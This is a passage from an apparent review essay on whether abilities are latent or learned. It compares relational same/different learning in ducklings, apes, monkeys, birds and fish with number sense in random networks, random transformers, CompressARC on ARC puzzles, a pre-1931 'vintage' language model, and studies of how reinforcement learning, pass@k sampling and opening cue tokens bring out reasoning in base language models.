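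One explanation is that the symbol creates the ability by making a hard task easy. A chimpanzee with a token for "same" can attach it to the pairs AA and BB and then match the tokens, which is no harder than matching two cups. Hochmann suggests that the word "same" may do this for children. The alternative is that the chimpanzee could already see the relation, and learned from the tokens that the experimenter cared about relations rather than objects.

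Token training makes it hard to tell whether a chimpanzee already had the ability or acquired it, because the training teaches much of the solution. To use the tokens correctly, the chimpanzee must learn to treat AA and BB alike and CD differently. It has then already learned to work out the relation within each pair, and only has to compare the pairs. Success after token training is therefore weak evidence that the ability was there before.

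Apes that succeed without symbols are better evidence. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* cites a study in which some, but not all, gorillas and orangutans with no symbol training passed the task. So at least some great apes don't need symbols, even if symbols help. They did need training on the task itself, though only on a small number of examples. To find out what the tokens contribute, researchers would have to randomly assign apes to token training or equally long training on something else, then test both groups without tokens.

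### Twenty thousand trials

Monkeys find relational matching much harder. The capuchin study used five monkeys that already knew how to match identical pictures on a touchscreen. In the first experiment, they had to match pairs by relation, with only four displays. Three monkeys reached 80 percent correct, after 4,839, 9,908 and 20,170 trials. The researchers stopped training the other two after about 15,000 trials each. When the pictures were replaced with new ones, none of the three successful monkeys reached that standard within the first 192 trials, so they had apparently learned which pictures went together without learning the rule.

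The second experiment used 288 displays, which made memorising much harder. After 9,600 trials with two icons in each display, all five monkeys scored at chance. They then switched to four-icon displays and had still not reached the required score after another 9,600 trials. The researchers continued training one of them, a female called Roberta. For a long time she did well when the sample icons were identical and badly when they differed. Then the pattern reversed, and eventually she managed both. It took her 21,888 trials to reach a steady 70 percent. She scored 66 percent with new four-icon displays and 68 percent with two-icon displays, on which she had earlier failed. By then she had done more than 41,000 trials, counting only the main stages.

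By contrast, Smirnova and colleagues (2015) reported that crows trained only to match identical items chose the pair with the right relation when they were later shown pairs. A bird that has learned to pick whatever is the same as the sample already has much of the rule and only has to apply it to pairs, which is a good reason not to call the crows untrained. But the capuchins had also learned to match identical items, and they still failed the relational task. The training alone can't explain the crows' success, so they must also have relied on something built in or learned earlier in life.

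Other members of the crow family also generalise well. Wright and Kelly describe experiments in which animals judged whether two pictures were the same or different, a first-order relation. Monkeys and pigeons took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the task with a set of eight pictures, and then scored 50 percent, or chance, on new ones. The researchers kept doubling the set. Monkeys did as well on new pictures as on familiar ones once the set reached 128 pictures, and pigeons once it reached 256. Clark's nutcrackers also needed 128 to do equally well on both, but they already scored 66 percent on new pictures after training with only eight.

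Nutcrackers hide thousands of pine seeds and find them again months later, so Wright and Kelly's group suspected that this way of life had improved their grasp of relations. They then tested ten magpies, which depend much less on hidden food, and the magpies did equally well. Wright and Kelly conclude that skill with relations appears to be part of the evolved brain of both species. But the nutcrackers came from the wild, and their earlier experience was unrecorded. The results show that these birds learn more efficiently than monkeys or pigeons, needing fewer examples to generalise, but they don't show how much of that efficiency was present at hatching.

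### What slow learning shows

Archerfish knock insects off leaves by spitting water at them, so they can indicate a choice by spitting at a shape on a screen. Newport, Wallis and Siebeck (2015), in *Same/Different Abstract Concept Learning by Archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)*, rewarded some fish for hitting a pair of identical shapes and others for hitting a pair of different ones. Five fish reached the main training, which used six shapes in changing combinations. Only one reached the required score in up to 600 trials. Its accuracy fell to 53 percent with new shapes, no better than chance, and another 750 trials with 60 shapes did not help. Two of the other fish got 150 extra trials with a bitter pellet for every mistake and did not improve.

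In a control test, all five fish learned to pick one particular shape out of four within nine sessions of 30 trials, so they could see the shapes and still wanted the food. This makes it more likely that the relation itself was the problem. But 600 trials is little training compared with what the other animals received. Monkeys and pigeons needed several thousand to learn their first eight pictures, and Roberta would also have failed if her training had stopped that early. The same caution applies to the baboons that failed relational matching with displays of two and four icons, because they had only 928 trials in those conditions.

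| Animals | Preparation | Result with new items (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ducklings | 25 minutes watching one pair, no reward | 68% of ducklings followed the right relation |
| Monkeys and pigeons | 3,000–4,000 trials with eight pictures | 50% of choices correct |
| Nutcrackers | training with the same number of pictures | 66% of choices correct |
| Roberta, a capuchin | 21,888 trials with four-icon displays, after many others | 66% of choices correct |
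| Best archerfish of five | up to 600 trials with six shapes | 53% of choices correct |

Kacelnik said that the ducklings had learned much faster than other species and "with a similar level of precision". But the ducklings' percentage is a share of birds, while the other species' percentages are shares of choices, so similar figures don't necessarily mean similar precision. A nutcracker that chooses correctly 66 percent of the time is using the relation imperfectly. If 68 percent of ducklings choose correctly, every duckling might have a weak preference, or about a third might have a strong one while the rest choose at random.

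The trial counts also include trials spent learning things other than the relation. An animal has to discover that touching the screen brings food, that the position of a picture doesn't matter, and that it should compare the pictures instead of memorising them. The three successful capuchins needed on average 65 percent fewer trials for their second set of pictures than for their first, although they showed no sign of having learned the rule. Some of the trials on the first set must therefore have gone into learning how the task worked. Small sets also reward memorising, because an animal that memorises four displays earns as much food as one that understands them.

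Slow learning is therefore poor evidence that an animal lacks a sense of relations, and equally poor evidence that training brought out one it had all along. A hidden ability should appear after a little practice and work at once on new items. Roberta's ability took tens of thousands of trials to appear and was still unreliable on new displays, so she showed that a capuchin has the *potential* to match relations, given an enormous amount of practice.

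Fast learning can also be misleading evidence of a general ability. Imprinting is specialised, so a duckling that uses "same" to choose whom to follow may not be able to use it for anything else. Senft calls ducklings far better at the task than seven-month-old babies, noting that they need only one example pair where babies need four, but the two learn under different conditions. A duckling watches its pair for 25 minutes during the first day or two after hatching, when its brain is ready to imprint on a mother, while a baby in a laboratory has nothing so important at stake.

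Wright and Kelly suggest imprinting some ducklings on pairs and others on single objects or a real mother, letting them grow up, and then training them all on the same picture task that the monkeys and pigeons did. If the ducks that had imprinted on pairs learned faster, the early sense of "same" would be available to the rest of the bird's mind. They might instead show only a bias towards answering "same" or "different", or no effect.

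### One step at a time

Judging whether two objects match takes one step. Relational match-to-sample takes three, because the animal has to judge each pair and then compare the results. An algebra problem may take dozens, each using the result of the one before. The newborn and duckling experiments test only the single-step judgment, so they are evidence for a built-in sensitivity to simple relations, but not for or against an ability to chain relations together. The infants who lost track after four syllables might find a long chain difficult, but they were only 11 months old, and most of them will later be able to do algebra.

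Imprinting could also test whether ducklings register a relation between relations. Suppose a duckling imprints on four objects in two pairs, AA and BB. Both pairs have the same internal relation, because the objects in each are identical. The duckling then chooses between two new sets. In CD with EF, the two relations also agree, because both pairs are unlike. In GG with HI, they differ. A duckling that goes by variety should follow GG with HI, because that set has three kinds of object, which is closer than four to the two kinds it first saw. A duckling that looks for identical objects should also follow GG with HI. Only a duckling that had registered the relation between relations would have a reason to follow CD with EF.

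## Experiments with networks untrained altogether or untrained in the subject

A network with random weights has had no experience, so nothing it does can come from experience of its own. A newly hatched duckling, by contrast, has already heard sounds through its shell that nobody recorded. Researchers can also train a network on material they have chosen and leave one subject out. Even then, a success may owe a lot to the people who design the network and to the testers, who write the prompts and often train the part that turns the network's activity into an answer.

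### A number sense from random weights

Newborn babies and many animals can judge roughly how many things they see without counting them. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for this number sense in a network they had trained only to name the objects in about 1.2 million photographs. They removed the part that does the naming and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures, each containing between 1 and 30 dots or other shapes.

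More dots usually means more ink and more crowding, so a unit that responds to ink can seem to respond to number. To guard against this, the researchers drew three sets of pictures. In the first, the dots varied freely in size and spacing. In the second, their total area and density stayed the same whatever the number. In the third, the items had different shapes and were spread over a constant area. A unit counted as number-selective if its response changed with the number of items but not with the set. Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6 percent) met this test. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, much like neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex.

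In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported number-selective units in a network with random weights, which showed that training on photographs wasn't needed to produce them. KAIST, their university in South Korea, presents the finding as evidence that innate abilities can arise from a network's wiring alone. An earlier version of the work, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), made its "untrained" network by shuffling the weights of a trained one. That test was slightly less clean, because shuffling destroys the learned patterns but keeps the learned mix of large and small weights.

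Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, describe how random weights can produce a unit that responds most strongly to ten dots. Some units in the early layers respond more strongly as the number of dots grows, and others respond less strongly. Later units add these responses together in different proportions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one early unit responds to 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 dots with strengths 0, 5, 8, 9 and 9, and another with strengths 9, 8, 6, 3 and 0. A later unit that adds them gets 9, 13, 14, 12 and 9, so its response peaks at ten dots. Random weights produce thousands of such mixtures, with peaks at different numbers.

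Zhang and Wu (2020) argued in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* that finding number-selective units was a statistical mistake. Nasr's group had used only seven pictures for each combination of number and set. When Zhang and Wu repeated the test on a network trained on photographs, the share of units that passed fell to about 2 percent with 20 pictures per combination and to zero with 80. With seven pictures, 12.8 percent of units in a random network passed, more than in the trained network, and that share also shrank as they added pictures.

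This is a good objection to the claim that the units respond *only* to number, but a weaker one to the claim that they respond to number at all. A unit whose responses had nothing to do with number should pass the first half of the test about one time in a hundred, so chance is unlikely to explain 12.8 percent. The second half disqualifies any unit whose response also depends on the set, and a test with more pictures detects smaller dependences. The most likely explanation is that most of these units respond to number and also, slightly, to how the dots look.

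Zhang and Wu then trained a network on number directly, with 9,600 labelled pictures. About 60 percent of its units still passed with 100 pictures per combination. But the network's accuracy at naming the number fell from 95.6 to 64.2 percent when the sizes of the objects varied 50 percent more than in training. So even with extensive training in the subject, the network didn't learn to represent number independently of the objects.

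Another objection is that the random network picks up a simple property of images. Any picture can be broken down into stripes of different widths, directions and strengths. Paul and colleagues added up the strengths, a quantity they call aggregate Fourier power, and found that the total depends on how many items there are and hardly at all on their size, spacing or shape. It grows roughly with the square root of the number, so four times as many dots give about twice the power. In Kim's network, the units whose responses rise steadily with number follow this quantity more closely than they follow number. The comparison did not cover the units that respond most to a particular number. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* describes an even simpler model, which tracks number regardless of the size and spacing of the dots using only filters that detect local contrast,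 with each filter's response scaled by the others.

These findings explain the random network's number sense but don't show that it is illusory. If a simple quantity tracks number in nearly all pictures, a system that measures it can judge number. But this ability is not very abstract. A unit that relies on stripes can't treat three knocks on a door and three dots alike, because knocks have no stripes. Zhang and Wu cite evidence that newborn babies, by contrast, respond to number across different senses.

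The random network also can't do anything with number until somebody adds a part that gives answers. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's activity which of two pictures had more dots. It was right 84.5 percent of the time with a random network and 85.4 percent with one trained on photographs. The random network supplied a signal that varies with number, and the classifier learned from labelled pairs of pictures which way that signal moves when there are more dots. A duckling that follows the matching pair hasn't been taught which pair is correct, so the duckling experiment is better evidence of a built-in ability that the animal can use.

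### Random transformers

Most language models use a network design called the *transformer*. It has an input layer that gives each symbol a code (a list of numbers), middle layers that combine the codes, and an output layer that turns the result into a guess at the next symbol. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) set the middle layers at random, froze them, and trained only the input and output layers. They reasoned that if the network then succeeds, the middle layers could already do the task, and training only had to find the right code.

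They used four tasks:

- **Sums that wrap round.** The network adds two numbers and starts again from zero at 199, as a clock does at twelve, so 150 + 100 gives 51.
- **Looking up a marker.** Given a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 and then b, the right answer is 2.
- **Adding ten-digit numbers**, one digit at a time.
- **Checking brackets.** The network judges whether every bracket in a row of up to 60 has a partner.

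Networks that represented each symbol with 1,024 values got everything right. Networks that used 16 values did much worse, and so did wide networks in which the researchers trained only the output layer.

| Task | 1,024 values, input and output trained | 16 values, input and output trained | 1,024 values, output only trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums that wrap round | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Looking up a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
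| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Checking brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The last column comes closest to showing what the random network can do with random codes, and on three of the four tasks it can do very little. Choosing the codes is therefore part of solving the task. For the sums that wrap round, the trained input layer placed the numbers around a circle, where adding a number means turning by some angle. This solves much of the problem before the middle layers do anything.

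The bracket task is better evidence for a mechanism that was there from the start. It has only four symbols, and the network still scored 100 percent when the codes for position were also left random. In that case training adjusted only about 8,000 numbers, which leaves much less room for it to have added the solution. But a network can also score higher on this task than on the others without solving it properly.

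Some evidence suggests that the middle layers contribute a good deal. Zhong and Andreas also asked their networks to memorise arbitrary pairings, which no random network could contain in advance. A fully trained network memorised about 80 percent of them, while one with random middle layers memorised under 5 percent. If trained codes can hold so little by themselves, they probably don't contain the whole method for adding ten-digit numbers.

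The random layers have limits, though. When Zhong and Andreas had random transformers imitate other networks, the error rose sharply as the targets widened from 12 values to 16 and 32. They argue that training steers the network into a small part of its possible activity, where the random weights happen to do something useful. A wider network has more such parts for training to find. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about ten million trained numbers did no better than a fully trained one with 0.7 million. Its sentences were mostly grammatical but often made no sense, such as "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower".

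The table shows which parts need training, but not how much training they need. If the random transformer needed far fewer examples than a fully trained one, that would be better evidence that the ability was already there. The networks also had a trained code for every symbol they saw, so they did nothing comparable to the ducklings, which chose between shapes and colours they had never seen.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with entirely random weights and no training carry out a standard statistical method called a kernel estimator. This method predicts the answer for a new case by averaging the answers to known examples, with more weight on the examples closest to the new case. The result is striking as mathematics, but we can learn little about latent reasoning from it, because the prompt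 contains all the answers and the transformer only averages them.

### Learning from a single puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes a system called CompressARC that starts from random weights for each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle, so it can't carry anything over from one to the next. The puzzles come from ARC, Chollet's collection of unfamiliar problems. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden change, and a last grid to which the solver must apply the same change.

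It works by looking for a short description of the puzzle. Someone describing a floor of a hundred tiles over the telephone could read out every tile, but it is quicker to say "black and white alternately, starting with black". That description also predicts the colour of a tile hidden under a rug. Similarly, Liao and Gu want the shortest computer program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything allowed in the missing grid. A program that uses the hidden rule will usually be shorter than one that lists every square, and it will fill the missing grid correctly.

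Nobody can search through all possible programs, so they search a much smaller family. Each program feeds some numbers into a small network, which produces a guess at every grid, and then corrects the mistakes in the grids it was given. The length to be minimised is roughly

**L = KL(input ‖ noise) + cross-entropy(guess, known grids).**

The first term measures how much information the program has to store in the network's input, compared with feeding it pure noise. The second measures how much information it takes to correct the guess. The missing grid appears in neither term, so nothing rewards the system for any particular answer. CompressARC adjusts both the weights and the input over 2,000 small steps to reduce the total, then reads off the answer.

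In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on where it lies. After 50 steps, CompressARC was copying the dividing lines into the answer. By step 200 it was filling the spaces between them with blobs of colour, and by step 350 most boxes had the right colour. Liao and Gu examined the input at the end and found nearly all the stored information in four places. These held the positions of the lines and a table that paired each direction with a colour, much as a person would write down the rule.

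CompressARC solved 20 percent of ARC's evaluation puzzles and 34.75 percent of its training puzzles, with two guesses at each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the annual report on the ARC competition, lists it as the third-place paper and says it took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. Liao and Gu also trained an ordinary image network on each puzzle alone, and it solved 0.75 percent. Both had the same data, so the difference must come from the method and the design.

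CompressARC's designers built a lot into the network. It treats a puzzle the same way if the grids are rotated, the colours swapped or the examples reordered. It has ready-made operations for shifting a pattern by one square and for carrying a value along a row. It also has separate storage for facts about rows, columns, colours and combinations of these, which is why it had a place to store a table of directions and colours. CompressARC never trains on the ARC training puzzles, but its designers used them to decide what to build in. This may be partly why it does better on those puzzles than on the evaluation set, though the evaluation puzzles may also be harder.

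A program with such knowledge built in can solve puzzles even without learning. Liao and Gu list one that solved 40 percent of a different, private set of ARC puzzles by searching through handmade rules. A high score without training may therefore show only that the programmers understood the puzzles well.

CompressARC's designers gave it a preference for some kinds of rule, as evolution does for an animal, but didn't supply the rule for any one puzzle. Before its 2,000 steps the system can't solve anything, so it doesn't have a latent ability that the puzzle brings out. It does learn very efficiently in a narrow field, which challenges the assumption that abstract rules can only come from enormous amounts of data. Its built-in preferences are also narrow. CompressARC can extend a pattern over short distances but not long ones, and in a puzzle that needed a long extension it drew the first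 part correctly and then guessed.

### What unrelated pictures teach about quantity

Random networks did almost as well as trained ones at judging which picture had more dots, but Cho and colleagues found a harder task that separated them, which was judging which picture had the higher *proportion* of white dots. The picture with the higher proportion can have fewer white dots, as when one picture has three out of four and the other has six out of twelve. Young children often get such cases wrong, and older children do better. In these cases, a classifier reading the random network was right 49.9 percent of the time, which is chance, while one reading the network trained on photographs was right 60.6 percent of the time.

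The photographs came with the names of objects, not numbers or proportions, so this looks like transferred ability, though a modest one. The pairs were close together, which makes the task hard, but 60.6 percent is still far from reliable.

To see what training had changed, Cho and colleagues treated the network's activity as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. The point moves in one direction as the number of dots changes and in another as the proportion changes. If the two directions are close, it is hard to read one quantity without interference from the other. In all twelve network designs they tried, training on photographs moved the directions further apart and reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of number and proportion. They then altered the activity directly. Pushing the directions apart made each quantity less dependent on the other but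 hardly changed how accurately a classifier could read them, while increasing the overlap made the readings less accurate. The reduced overlap is therefore the more likely reason for the better score.

Cho and colleagues trained networks on artificial pictures instead of photographs, ranging from random noise and regular stripes to elaborate patterns drawn by small graphics programs. The networks learned, again without labels, to give similar responses to altered copies of the same picture. Training on the structured patterns also separated number from proportion.

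A network can therefore get better at representing number and proportion separately without training on images of real objects or being taught anything about number. It does need training material with some structure, which here came from the people who wrote the graphics programs. This is limited evidence about reasoning in general, because the experiment concerns two simple properties of pictures, and a classifier still had to learn how to read them.

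### A language model from 1930

Leaving a subject out is much harder with language, because a modern language model learns from a large share of the public web, which covers almost every subject. One solution is to use text from before the subject existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a "vintage" model trained only on English text from before 1931. Talkie has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. None of it should contain a computer program, because digital computers did not exist yet.

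Levine and colleagues gave vintage models a standard test of programming in Python, a language that dates from about 1990. The prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the researchers counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt worked. They also trained a "modern twin" for each vintage model, with the same architecture but text from the web. (The twin of talkie itself is public, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers it for comparisons of this kind.)

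The vintage models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. Every correct solution was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie had to write the decoding function, and did so correctly by repeating the first function with one plus sign changed to a minus.

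Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but there is a simpler explanation. A model that copies the nearest program and changes a symbol or two has only a few signs to change, and with 100 attempts it could change the right one by luck. The failed attempts would help show whether it was guessing. It probably was if they changed signs at random, while if most of them changed the correct sign but got something else wrong, the model was probably responding to the word "decode". Another check is to give it an encoding function whose decoder needs a different kind of change, such as one that reverses the message and then shifts the letters.

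Even a real success here would be transferred ability. People used letter-shifting ciphers two thousand years before Python, and English books from before 1931 explain them. Python also borrows English words such as "return" and "for" and ordinary signs for arithmetic. The examples in the prompt supplied the rest of the notation. That left talkie to connect an old idea with a new way of writing it, as people do in much of their own reasoning.

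The failures are hard to interpret. The modern twin has read plenty of Python, so its lead over talkie mostly shows the value of having studied the subject. Levine and colleagues found that talkie was about as good as its twin at core language and numeracy tasks, but worse on average across standard tests. Removing questions that a reader in 1930 couldn't have understood roughly halved that gap. Errors in the scanned text may explain part of the rest. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on the output of conventional text-recognition software reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

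A twin trained on the web with all the code removed would be a better comparison. Training talkie on a measured amount of Python would be better still, because it would show how fast the model learns programming. That would test its potential, whereas a few examples in a prompt mostly test what it can already do. Performance also rises slowly with size, so a larger model could do better. In April 2026 the team was training one at the level of GPT-3, which it hoped to release that summer. It estimated that it could find over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

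Some modern information leaked into talkie's training data, although the team describes vintage models as free of contamination by construction. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he signed, and the larger model contains some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Such facts get in through misdated books, or through introductions and footnotes that later editors added. Facts about Roosevelt don't help a model write Python, so the leaks probably don't explain the programming results, but they would matter a great deal in a test where one sentence could give away the answer.

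The conversational version of talkie has had more exposure to the present. The team trained it to follow instructions using ratings by Claude, a modern language model, and then trained it on artificial conversations between Claude and talkie. After this training, the 7-billion-weight version wrote in bulleted lists, like a web article.

### Could it discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a far more ambitious test, which Levine and colleagues mention as one of their inspirations. Researchers would train a model on text up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as a curving of space and time. A model that produced the theory without having read it would have reached one of the hardest ideas in physics by reasoning rather than recall.

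However, much of the material the model would need was in print by the end of 1911. Einstein had published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and a prediction that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory didn't explain. Putting these together would still be a tremendous achievement. Most of the material was in German or French, so a model like talkie, trained mainly on English text, would miss a good deal of it.

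The wording of the question could also give the answer away. "Could gravity be a curvature of space and time?" contains the central idea, and a model might simply agree and add plausible mathematics. A fairer tester would describe Mercury's orbit and the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity, then ask for a theory. Even then, a tester who picked the answer most like Einstein's out of ten thousand would be contributing to the result, because physicists in 1911 couldn't have recognised that answer so easily. The tester could avoid this by having the model choose its own best answer and judging only that one.

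We would learn very little from a failure. Almost every physicist of the time failed the same test, and Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to the final equations. Colleagues also taught him the mathematics and pointed out his mistakes. A model that fails after writing for a few minutes has not had a comparable chance.

A series of discoveries of varying difficulty would be more informative. Levine and colleagues suggest a 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and a 1942 photocopying patent. If models reached the easier discoveries first, and then some of the harder ones as they got larger, researchers could watch the ability grow instead of getting a single yes-or-no result.

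They have already tried a gradual measure like this on events rather than ideas. They calculated how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were according to talkie. The descriptions became more improbable for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Applied to inventions, the same method could compare the real design with plausible designs that don't work. A model that gave the working helicopter a higher probability than the faulty ones would show some grasp of why it flies, even if it could never have drawn up the patent itself.

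## Experiments that draw reasoning out of base language models

Talkie's training text contained no programming, so its testers knew that its few successes in Python came from what it had learned about other subjects. Testers can't be sure of this with an ordinary base model. Such a model may also have learned to reason about a subject without showing this in its usual answers. Experimenters therefore look for the smallest intervention that brings the reasoning out, and ask whether the intervention could have taught the model to reason that way.

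In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to reasoning problems and found that language models' scores rose sharply (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*). They gave the models no worked examples and didn't change their weights. The added sentence was the same for every problem, so it couldn't contain the solution to any of them.

The sentence probably helped for the same reason that paper helps a person multiply 47 by 36. A language model writes one token at a time and does a limited amount of computing for each. Writing out the steps lets it use earlier results instead of fitting the whole calculation into the computing available for an immediate answer. On Harding and Sharadin's conditional account of capability, the models could already solve these problems, and the sentence only improved the conditions for doing so.

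### Rewarding right answers

Developers now get much larger gains from reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem several times, say eight, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. If all eight fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns next to nothing from that problem, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains.

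RL therefore has to start from solutions that the model already writes sometimes, which is a reason to suspect that it brings reasoning out instead of creating it. But each round of training changes what the model writes in the next round, so many small changes could lead to solutions that the base model would never have produced.

Models trained with RL often stop to check their work or go back and try another method, and some researchers described this behaviour as emerging during training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, point out that seeing a behaviour after training doesn't establish that the model lacked the ability before. They also cite a finding by Shao and colleagues that even random rewards improve reasoning in some models. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so they can't teach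 mathematics and must be strengthening habits the model already had.

### Many attempts at the same problem

One way to find out what a base model can do is to let it try again and again. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. (Talkie's testers used this standard with k = 100.) If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

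**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k,**

and averaging this over all the problems gives the expected pass@k.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL), using six sets of mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, the RL versions did better. When the models had tens or hundreds of attempts and needed only one correct answer, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva set, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

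RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent, and after RL it solves A in 90 percent and B in none. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model solves only A.

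Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write, but doesn't give it new ones. On AIME 2024, a math competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model solved if given enough attempts.

Their second argument was that the base model finds the RL model's solutions about as probable as the solutions it tends to write itself. But the comparison covered only two problems, and the measure averages over all the tokens in a solution. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a one in 10,000 chance. Compared with a token the base model was sure of, that token changes the measure by less than one percent, yet the base model would almost never write that solution.

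### How much 256 attempts can hide

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, since 1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92. Pass@256 scores therefore differ little between a model that fails on nearly every attempt and one that never fails.

Guessing can also produce a correct answer when a model gets many attempts. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these 1,000 numbers at random each time has about a 23 percent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. A model that can narrow the answer down to an even number below 100 has only 50 candidates, so it has a more than 99 percent chance of guessing the answer in 256 attempts without solving the problem.

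To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the correct answers, choosing problems that the models solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 of these, and 24 had at least one attempt with correct reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern was similar in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. However, the models in that comparison had received some further training before RL. Guessing therefore isn't the main explanation, although six AIME problems is a small sample.

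Pass@k also relies on an answer key to find the correct attempt, which a base model may be unable to pick out of its own 256 answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a base model made 16 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems. At least one attempt was correct for 36 problems, but the most frequent answer was correct for only 20. Producing a correct answer among 16 attempts shows some ability, but to pass an exam the model would also have to choose that answer without the key.

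The evidence is much more convincing when p is large. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) selected 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, and that its RL version got right. They sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It solved each of the 29 at least once, and on average 23.5 percent of its attempts were correct. Guessing can't explain a rate that high, so the base model could already solve these problems, though not reliably.

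Pass@k can also detect a real gain. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on long worked solutions written by a stronger model, a method called *distillation*. Its pass@k score stayed well above its base model's however many attempts both had. So more attempts don't always let a base model catch up, and a stronger model seems able to supply solutions that the base model would hardly ever find.

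### Two opening tokens

Repeated attempts show that a model's possible answers include correct solutions. It is more useful to know that the model will reach them on its first attempt if it starts in the right way, and a cue can show this.

Wang and colleagues noticed that half of the correct answers from the base model Olmo-3-7B began with a full stop and two line breaks, compared with 14 percent of its wrong answers. They wondered what would happen if they wrote the beginning of the answer themselves and let the model continue.

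To choose an opening, the researchers listed 20 two-token candidates that the model was already likely to produce. They had the model complete its answer to 30 training problems from each candidate, 16 times per problem, and kept the one whose answers agreed most often. They didn't use the correct answers at this stage, so the choice of opening couldn't give the model information about them. For Olmo, the method selected a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay".

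With those two tokens, Olmo's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 42 to 78 percent on a single attempt. A version of the model trained with RL scored 75 percent. Another base model, Qwen3-14B, went from 72 to 87 percent when its answers began with "Alright" and a comma.

"Okay" contains no mathematics and was the same for all 500 problems, so it supplied almost none of the solution to any of them. The score of 78 percent is therefore strong evidence that the base model already had the ability to solve most of these problems.

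The "Okay" cue changed how Olmo worked. After "Okay", 97 percent of answers contained a phrase about checking, compared with 5 percent of the answers that began with "To". The average answer also grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Some other openings made Olmo's answers roughly twice as long as "Okay" did, yet it did worse with them than with no cue. "Okay" also helped when Wang and colleagues cut all the answers off at the same length, from 1,000 tokens upwards.

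The position of "Okay" also mattered. In a separate test, the model scored 69 to 71 percent when the first or second paragraph began with "Okay", compared with 38 percent without it. Placing it at the start of the third or a later paragraph lowered the score to between 23 and 30 percent, presumably because the model was already answering in a different way.

RL taught the models to use these same openings, raising the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. When Wang and colleagues compared each base model with its RL version token by token, the two differed most in the first two tokens and fairly little after that. So a good part of RL's effect in these runs was to make the model start in a way that already worked.

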